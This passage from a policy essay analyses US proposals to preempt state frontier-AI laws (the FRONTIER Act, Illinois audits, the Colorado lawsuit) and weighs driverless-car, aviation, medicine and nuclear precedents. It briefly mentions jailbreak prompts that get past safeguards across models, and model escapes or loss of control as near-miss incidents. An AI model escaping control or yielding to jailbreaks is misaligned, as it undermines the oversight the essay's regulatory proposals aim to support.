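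The moratorium contained no federal rules for AI developers. Its supporters mostly said that Congress would write those later. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, identifies a legal problem with this approach. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private actors in that field.

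The moratorium was also extremely broad. Bullock compares it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which legislators wrote after decades of experience with air travel. That act barred state rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left states free to regulate airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. The AI moratorium covered "artificial intelligence systems" in general, so it could even have applied to California's permits for driverless cars.

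Republicans tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill in November 2025, but that attempt failed too.

### The executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The attorney general created the task force in a January memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, and asked for a draft federal law to override conflicting state laws. The draft was to leave state child-safety laws alone, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025).

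An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must refer the law to the task force, the Justice Department must go to court, and a judge must grant an injunction.

The first case departed slightly from that route. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. The Commerce Department had not yet published its list, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the Justice Department's move as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

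Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that Colorado's law was the only one the order had singled out. The law requires companies to guard against discrimination by software used for decisions such as mortgages and hiring. The Justice Department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempts software designed to increase diversity.

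That argument would not help the government against the frontier-AI laws, since requiring audits or incident reports does not treat people differently by race or sex. The government would need another theory, such as a claim that these laws burden interstate commerce. Jenner & Block notes that the government's Colorado complaint did not mention interstate effects.

### The three-year bar proposed in June 2026

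On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI.

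Unlike the moratorium, this draft offered a federal replacement for state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft closely followed the state template, requiring published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. It went further than Illinois on audits. Every six months, a federally licensed "independent verification organization" would have checked whether each large developer complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate.

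Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Trahan's office also said in the document that the bill would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

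Courts would have had difficulty applying the word "development." Illinois's audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, which covers both testing before release and the company's internal use of its models. A developer would argue that the audit regulates development, and the state could reply that at least part of it concerns use. The word "performance" in the failed 2017 car bills was open to a similar dispute.

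Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was wary of strict requirements on companies. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a useful test for the later bills.

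### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier-model parts of the draft and introduced them in July as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending, both over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
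|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework and yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

The bill corrects several faults in the state template. Its spending test covers a new company with rich investors and few customers, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold misses. A developer would also have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, even if nobody had been hurt.

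A verifier would also judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its promises. The developer would still hire its own verifier, but the verifier would have a reason to be strict, because the government could revoke its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

Verifiers would apply a less reassuring standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a higher catastrophic risk than a less useful one, and two verifiers could reach quite different estimates of the benefits and the risk.

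The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could limit an order to certain users, purposes or means of access, much as California's DMV can now shrink a robotaxi fleet without closing the service. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground.

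The bill also lets a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Developers are learning to build capable models with less computing, so the government might someday need to cover smaller training runs, and Congress would have to pass a new law to allow that.

### Which state laws the FRONTIER Act would displace

The June draft would have barred state laws on model development in general. The FRONTIER Act would instead indefinitely bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting.

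Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. But the bill does not define "new", and a court could read it in at least three ways:

- An obligation is new if a state adopts it after the federal act, in which case all three state laws would survive.
- An obligation is new if it goes beyond what the federal act requires, so states could keep duties that match the federal ones.
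- Any special duty on AI developers in these areas is new, which would end most of the three laws.

The official summary supports the last reading, and so does the bill's text, which forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them. It would be much safer for Congress to say which reading it intends.

Whistleblower protection is not one of the three subjects the FRONTIER Act would preempt, so the employee protections in the California and Illinois laws would probably stand. More surprisingly, a state ban on releasing unsafe models might stand too. New York removed such a ban from its RAISE Act in 2026, and California's governor has since proposed state safety standards and an emergency shutdown power. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act would displace the light duties states have enacted but leave room for them to enact heavier ones. A developer would argue that a state shutdown order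 conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders, and might well win.

Some critics of the June draft welcomed the change. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases republished. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed in August for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to committee on July 23. Like the pending driverless-car bills, the bill lapses on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

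### Proposals from September to November

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. In September, Stan relayed a Reuters report that the draft would override state AI laws and create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

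The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. But a federal power to block releases would be stronger than anything in the three state laws. If a federal agency used that power well, states would have much less reason to keep their own rules.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, but a company that supports a light state law may still prefer an even lighter federal one.

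On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for another bipartisan bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It takes the opposite approach to state law, setting a federal minimum that states may exceed. The government would assign evaluators to developers, whereas companies hire their own under Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act. The government could also order a company to correct a problem.

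### Federal equivalents in the state laws

State law already includes a way to avoid duplicating federal rules. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. If it breaks them, it also breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer meet that standard.

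New York's amended RAISE Act takes the same approach to its own incident reports. Because the state duty is suspended rather than repealed, it would apply again if the federal government withdrew its rules. But the federal rules need not require that reports also go to California, so the state could stop receiving direct reports of incidents involving companies based there.

The clauses cover only incident reports, so a developer could not use them to replace its safety framework or transparency report with a federal version. The clauses also depend on Congress leaving state law in place. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and courts read it as its sponsors intend, there would be no state reporting duty left for the federal one to replace.

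### One Illinois audit under five designs

These proposals and clauses amount to five designs. Illinois's yearly audit, which begins in January 2028, shows how they differ. Suppose that each design had become law on January 1, 2027, and consider two developers with models above 10^26 operations:

- Company A earns $60 billion a year and has spent $30 billion on AI in three years.
- Company B earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI in three years.

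Illinois would require an audit of both, because both have revenue above $500 million.

| Design | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Bar without replacement (ten-year moratorium) | No required audit until 2037 | No required audit until 2037 |
| Time-limited bar (June 2026 draft) | Federal check by January 2028, then every six months. Illinois's audit could begin in 2030 | The same |
| Ceiling (FRONTIER Act) | Yearly federal audit and six-monthly assessments. No Illinois audit | No required audit |
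| Floor (November outline) | Any federal evaluation, plus Illinois's audit | Any federal evaluation, plus Illinois's audit |
| Recognition (if Illinois extended it to audits) | One federal audit could satisfy both governments | Illinois's audit, unless a federal one covers the company |

Company A would face closer scrutiny under the FRONTIER Act than under Illinois law. Company B would escape that scrutiny because it has spent less than $1 billion and so is not "large" under the federal bill. The ban on state audits would still protect Company B, since it covers anyone who builds an AI model. Companies like B could exist because a training run of 10^26 operations can cost less than $150 million.

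Bullock argues that Congress should preempt state laws only where a federal policy replaces them. The FRONTIER Act preempts state laws only on subjects it regulates, but it blocks state audits even for developers that the federal audit does not cover. Congress could fix this by letting states keep their audits for those developers.

The FRONTIER Act's effective date could also determine whether there is a gap in audits. If the Act took effect on January 1, 2027, the first federal audits would be due about when Illinois's begin. If it took effect on July 1, 2028, Illinois's audits would stop that day, because the bill does not delay preemption past its effective date, and the first federal audits might not come until July 2029.

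The June draft had a different timing problem, because its three-year bar on state laws would have spanned seven releases at Anthropic's 2026 pace of one every five months. Bullock prefers two years, and pointed out in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not yet been released three years earlier. A short bar helps only if states can act when it ends, and Illinois, at least, would still have its audit law then.

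A floor would preserve the most state power but would duplicate work. Company A might have to explain the same test results to a federal evaluator and an Illinois auditor. Recognition would avoid most of that duplication and keep the Illinois audit available if Congress later weakened the federal evaluation.

### When Congress has preempted before

Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed how Congress divided power over earlier technologies, including aviation, nuclear energy and genetically modified food. They found that Congress usually preempts state law to prevent conflicting rules in a national industry, to restrain one state whose rules would bind everyone, or to use federal expertise. It usually replaces the state rules it removes with federal ones. The best time to preempt seems to be after state laws begin to conflict but before they become entrenched.

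Food labeling is the clearest success of federal preemption. In the late 1980s, many states were considering their own labeling laws, and manufacturers asked Congress for a single standard. Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The FRONTIER Act would copy part of that bargain by letting state attorneys general choose to receive its audit reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. Illinois could no longer improve the audit, but it could still punish a company that skipped it.

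The driverless-car record supports the lesson that federal preemption should come with a standard to replace the state rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins say that preemption needs a compromise between supporters of regulation and an industry that fears many state rules more than one federal rule. The timing for such a compromise looked good in 2017, but the car bills asked supporters of regulation to give up state control before any federal standard existed to replace it.

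The driverless-car record gives less support to the claim that companies need uniform rules. Waymo built services in California, Arizona, Texas and Georgia under quite different state systems, partly because a robotaxi fleet is local and a company can adjust its cars and procedures to each state. An AI developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so the strictest state's testing rule would affect what every customer gets. Fu and Phillips-Robins therefore find the case for federal control strongest in model development.

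Conflict between states was still hard to find in 2025, and the three frontier laws have since turned out nearly identical. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Representative Scott Peters contrasting the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork", but the three laws are too similar to fit that description.

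State laws may soon differ in substance, however, if Massachusetts and California adopt their proposals for outside testing. Fu and Phillips-Robins recall that Vermont provoked Congress with a similar departure when it required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after that law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that replaced it. Congress can evidently act quickly when it has to, so it does not need to preempt state AI laws in anticipation of what a state might do.

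They also describe a compromise that would suit the Illinois audit. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on car emissions but let California seek permission to keep stricter ones. Carmakers adapted to two standards. A similar waiver would let Illinois test its audit while most other states followed the federal rule.

### The case for federal control of development

Frazier and Thierer, who blame the failure of the 2017 car bills for many road deaths, want Congress to govern how companies develop AI models and leave states to deal with harmful uses. Bullock opposed the 2025 moratorium, but he agrees that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development.

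Supporters of federal preemption have a good case on expertise. Federal agencies have weapons scientists and classified intelligence, which they can use to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already assesses the national security risks of AI models.

But federal agencies do not always write the rules they are responsible for. NHTSA, for example, has no standard for driving systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing verifiers. If the under secretary missed that deadline, as California's DMV missed its own, nothing in the bill would give power back to the states.

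Congress could avoid this by following the 1966 vehicle-safety act, which displaced state standards only once federal ones were in effect. Under that approach, Illinois's audit requirement would end only when the first federal audits are due.

Separating development from use would also be difficult. If a company's own researchers use an unreleased model to write code for its successor, they are using one model and developing another. A state that could regulate only use might try to regulate this work, and a court would have to decide whether the state had exceeded its authority.

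### Powell's defense of state regulation

Domenic Powell, an administrative law fellow at the American Bar Association, defends state rules on both AI and driverless cars in The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism*. He was responding to law professor Richard Pierce, who had urged the Trump administration to replace a "chaotic combination of inconsistent rules" with federal ones.

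Powell's main warning comes from the 2008 financial crisis. A federal banking agency had stopped states from enforcing consumer protection laws against national banks, which were major funders of risky mortgages. Congress later limited that agency's power and allowed states to protect consumers more than federal law did. Powell's example is strong evidence against removing state enforcement while federal enforcement is weak. It applies less to a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would create a new federal regulator and let states enforce its rules.

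He also thinks critics exaggerate the chaos, because states coordinate. State banking regulators, for example, run joint examinations and share data. The frontier-AI laws support his view, since New York rewrote its act to match California's without a federal order. Driverless-car laws varied more, but Texas eventually adopted state authorization, as California had long before.

Finally, he argues that Congress can learn from state laws what a federal standard should contain. The FRONTIER Act shows this happening, as its frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports all resemble those in SB 53. States tried very different rules for driverless cars, so Congress could compare California's permits with Arizona's lighter approach and see how each state handled a serious crash.

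The states' coordination addresses Pierce's complaint about chaos, but it has produced three nearly identical AI laws, so there is less to learn from comparing them. The main exception is Illinois's audit requirement, which will not produce its first results until 2028. If Congress imposes a ceiling on state laws before then, it will have to decide on a national audit without knowing whether Illinois's version finds anything the companies missed.

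## How far driverless cars are a guide to frontier AI

If Congress sets national rules before Illinois's first audits, it will have to rely on experience with other technologies. Driverless cars are a sound guide to a particular rule only where they resemble frontier models in the way that matters for that rule. The two differ in how companies release them, what harm they can do, how many tasks they perform and how much control a state has over them.

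### Release and withdrawal

Robotaxi companies open one city at a time. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) report that commercial service has arrived in several Sun Belt cities, and that the leading company was providing more than 400,000 trips a week by spring 2026. When a fault shows up in one city, officials elsewhere have time to react, and the company can call its cars back to the garage. By contrast, a new AI model can reach every state on the day its developer releases it.

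A developer can still restrict a model that runs on its own computers. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the federal government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-U.S. citizens from using Fable or Anthropic's Mythos model.

The Cruise case showed the value of being able to suspend a service. That lesson applies to models that a company hosts, but not to published weights, which nobody can recall. The case for staged release is therefore stronger for open models than it was for cars. But holding back weights also limits outside scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from experts after vetoing SB 1047, points out that open weights let outside researchers inspect a model more deeply, including for safety.

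Models from different companies also share weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues note that people can reuse a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards, against many others. Pony.ai's rounding error, by contrast, did not endanger Waymo's passengers. Suspending one company does little to stop a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models, so quick warnings between developers matter more than they did for cars. California's yearly anonymous summary of AI incidents would come far too late to serve as such a warning.

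### Common crashes and rare catastrophes

Companies reported 927 crashes of self-driving cars in the year to June 2026, and researchers can compare the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. The catastrophes that California's AI law targets, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people, are too rare to measure this way, and there is no human rate to compare them with.

Suppose such catastrophes would happen on average once every 20 years in one case and once every 100 years in another. Suppose also that each comes with 100 near misses, such as thefts of weights or escapes that hurt nobody. These numbers are invented, but they show what five years of records could tell a regulator:

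| Average time between catastrophes | Chance of none in five years | Expected near misses in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | e^(−0.25) = 78% | 25 |
| 100 years | e^(−0.05) = 95% | 5 |

Five years without a catastrophe are likely whether the risk is low or high, so a regulator would learn very little from them. Near misses would help the regulator distinguish the two cases fairly well. That weakens the lesson that officials should count harms and strengthens the case for reporting events that hurt nobody. However, nobody knows the real ratio of near misses to catastrophes, and it may change as models improve.

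In aviation, NASA already collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Bommasani and colleagues explain. Confidentiality makes people more willing to report, but it also leaves the public with less information to check.

In their Washington Examiner article, Frazier and Thierer take the opposite lesson from driverless cars: "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance." A state can follow that advice for cars because crashes happen one at a time and officials can step in after the first few. With AI, the first result might be 50 deaths. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers may also act on well-grounded predictions, just as people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. But AI is a harder case, because physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands what a criminal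 could do with a new model. In the same report, Bommasani and colleagues call the science of AI evaluation immature.

Bommasani and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a model adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. Marginal risk is a partial substitute for the human baseline. Researchers could estimate this risk by giving one group of volunteers a model and another group only a search engine, then comparing how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

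Some AI harms, such as scams, are common enough to count much as officials count crashes. They mostly fall outside the frontier-AI laws.

### One task and many

A driverless car performs a single task, and its developer can list the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive. Unexpected situations can still arise within those limits. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated the bus's position from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct laser readings.

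A general model has no such list. The same model may write software and answer questions about viruses. People use models more narrowly than they could. Bommasani and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people mostly used its Claude models for software development and technical writing. But a developer cannot dismiss a dangerous use because it is rare.

The case for one standard test before release is weaker for frontier AI than for driverless cars, because no single test covers everything a general-purpose model might do. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that existing policies for driverless cars and industrial robots are insufficient even for other AI systems that act in the physical world. A text model that can do thousands of jobs has even less in common with a car than those systems do.

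Because frontier AI has so many uses, the case for limits on particular uses is stronger. A hospital that uses a model only to summarize notes can define the model's operating conditions, much as Waymo does for its cars, and test it under them. In a policy brief, the think tank interface draws on Britain's driverless-car act for a way to assign liability when AI agents cause harm. Under the act, the "user-in-charge" is not criminally liable for what the car does while it drives itself. This approach could work for an agent with a fixed role, but it would be harder to apply to one that asks permission for one step and takes the next by itself, because responsibility might pass back and forth many times in an hour.

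### Roads and data centers

California could end its 2016 dispute with Uber by revoking the cars' registrations, because a state decides which vehicles may use its roads. No state registers training runs, and a developer can train a model in one state for customers in another. If the developer uses the model only internally, another state, such as Illinois, may have little power over it.

This weakens the lesson that a state permit is a dependable way to control a technology. It strengthens the argument for federal rules on development, where the Carnegie study also found the case for federal action strongest. California is a partial exception because many leading developers have their offices there.

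Development does have one physical bottleneck, the advanced chips that developers need for training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals to control chips much as governments control the material for nuclear weapons. Few companies make the chips, which makes them easier to control, but they are harder to detect than radioactive material. A state could not police the chip trade on its own.

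A state has more power over the use of frontier AI within its borders. It can set conditions for use in its own agencies, schools and hospitals, roughly as it decides who may drive on its roads.

### Cummings and Koopman on AI

Missy Cummings flew fighter jets for the U.S. Navy, advised NHTSA on safety and now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in July 2023, she drew five lessons from the cars:

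- Human error does not disappear but moves from driving to writing the software.
- AI fails in ways that are hard to predict.
- A statistical guess is not the same as judgment under uncertainty.
- Maintaining a system matters as much as creating it.
- A failure can disrupt everything around the system, as when about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and trapped a driver among them.

In her slides *Deploying AI*, Cummings extends the lessons from driverless cars to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". She reasons that driverless cars and language models both make statistical guesses from their training data. She concludes that agencies should set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits, but she opposes a ban or a pause.

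The lesson about maintenance applies well to frontier AI. A model's safeguards can fall behind new methods of attack, just as a car that has learned one city's buses may misjudge another's. Her comparison of the dangers is out of date. She wrote that "a language model may give you nonsense, a self-driving car can kill you". By April 2026, CSIS reports, Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself, an ability that could do far more damage than one car if misused.

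In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Cummings asked companies and agencies to agree on certification criteria before public release. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), she objects to putting language models in charge of weapons or inside nuclear reactors, because the same question can produce different answers. This inconsistency also means that one successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. If a model handles a task correctly 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it has only a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 attempts without a mistake.

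Those criteria are the difficult part. In *Missy Cummings*, an episode of the Center for Auto Safety's podcast, Cummings doubted that anyone knows what "safe enough" means, even for cars. She also disclosed that she sometimes does paid work for California, which is relevant because she recommends permits like the state's.

Philip Koopman, a safety expert who taught at Carnegie Mellon, has written a book that uses robotaxis to explain the safety of other machines that learn. In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an interview on the podcast Embedded, he warns engineers not to confuse correct code with safety. Software can do exactly what its designers asked and still hurt someone if they overlooked a hazard. His partly hypothetical example is a rental scooter that locks its brakes when a payment fails, without checking whether anyone is riding it.

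The Cruise car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it fits this description. A language model that helps a criminal by following instructions accurately may also fit it. Koopman proposes listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and serious each hazard is, and putting the most effort into the largest risks. The method applies to any product, but a developer will find it much harder to complete the list for a general model than for a scooter.

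Koopman told an industry conference in June 2026 that testing alone cannot make embodied AI safe (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*). His point supports using safety cases for AI, though he was speaking about machines that act in the physical world.

Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* points to "fundamental differences" between language models that arrange words and machines that drive on public roads, and treats the cars as the more urgent problem because they endanger everyone who shares the road. This objection was stronger when language models only produced text. An agent that can run code on other people's computers also puts bystanders at risk.

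In *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*, Bryant Walker Smith (2023) uses driverless cars mainly to raise questions. He asks whether developers must prove that their products are safe or regulators must prove that they are dangerous, and who benefits when neither can. For deployed cars, California put the burden of proof on companies by requiring them to satisfy the DMV, whereas the state frontier-AI laws give developers the benefit of the doubt. Smith also suggests that centralization may matter more than automation. One company's software can repeat the same mistake in every car it drives, and a model with millions of users presents the same problem on a larger scale.

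### What a single history can show

There is no control group to show whether more people would have died in California, or Waymo would have grown faster, without the DMV's permit requirement. Comparing California with Arizona or Texas helps only a little, because the states' cities and workforces differ as well as their laws. Mallinson and colleagues nevertheless use state driverless-car policy as their main case for an argument about the future of American AI policy.

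Studying many provisions does not fully solve the problem, because the same agency wrote most of California's rules and a few companies supplied most of the evidence. If Waymo had failed and Cruise had succeeded, the whole record might look different.

Hindsight also makes early choices look easier than they were. On July 31, 2023, Mallinson and colleagues cited a prediction that 3.5 million self-driving vehicles would be on American roads by 2025. Five days earlier, Koopman had told Congress that the technology would need at least 5 years, and perhaps 25, to mature (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023).

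The first forecast was far too high. At 20 trips a day each, about 2,900 robotaxis could provide 400,000 trips a week. Koopman's forecast may still prove right, depending on what counts as mature, but it was little guide to how quickly Waymo would expand. A legislator in 2023 could not be sure which forecast to trust. Frazier and Thierer judge the 2017 bills by what Waymo's cars could do years later, which Congress could not have known when it voted.

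Bommasani and colleagues try to limit these problems in their historical cases by focusing on moments when a different rule could have changed the outcome. One such moment came in 2016, when California's DMV dropped its plan for a third-party driving test. But an examiner probably wouldn't have thought to test what a car does with a pedestrian trapped beneath it, so the test might not have prevented Cruise's worst crash.

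One case is better evidence of how a rule can fail than of how often it will. The disengagement rankings, for example, are good evidence that a public score can reward the wrong behavior. That lesson should apply to AI because companies in both industries gain much the same things from a good score. Estimating how many lives permits save would require many more cases.

### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

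Other histories would have suggested other priorities. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* makes the case for regulation from aviation and medicines.

This 2025 position paper credits tighter safety rules, including the 1958 act that created the FAA, with contributing to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. Aircraft also got better over those decades, so the rules don't explain all of the improvement. Cummings recalls that people died while aviation was still learning. She told Physics Today that during her three years flying F-18s, an average of one person a month died because of problems between pilots and their newly computerized aircraft.

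The paper's example from medicine is thalidomide, which caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies and showed the need for strict drug regulation and oversight of clinical trials. Medicines are a closer precedent than cars for requiring a company to prove safety before release. But a drug trial tests a specific treatment on a defined group of patients, and a general-purpose AI model has no such defined set of uses.

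Nuclear technology is a more common comparison than driverless cars for catastrophic risk. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. Some draw on nuclear safety regulation, which requires a developer to show that certain risks stay below preset limits. Others draw on nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits the amount it must pay and requires insurance. Lawmakers could use either idea in the AI laws, though governments controlled early nuclear technology while private companies lead in AI.

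Hatz argues that comparing different technologies can still be useful, because we learn from finding out why a policy would not transfer. With driverless cars, asking why Cruise's suspension would not work on published weights shows what an AI law has to do before release. Her review also covers the weaknesses of arguing from history, including the lack of counterfactuals and the "n=1 problem" of having only one case.

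The choice of historical examples can decide the conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues studied the early internet, tobacco and energy, and drew lessons from them about the importance of early safety choices, transparency and outside checks on companies' claims. In the tobacco case, weaker federal regulation overrode stronger state efforts, which is a warning about preemption. They add that AI companies do not necessarily have the same motives as tobacco companies. Frazier and Thierer instead cite nuclear power and flying cars as technologies that overregulation and lawsuits held back.

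A lesson deserves more weight when several industries have reached it separately. Aviation, medicine and road safety all have systems for reporting incidents after a product is in use. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) reports that safety cases are also established in the nuclear, automotive and aviation industries. It cautions that the few attempts to apply them to AI in such industries involve hypothetical systems and are hard to extend, and that the parallel work on frontier AI leaves questions unanswered.
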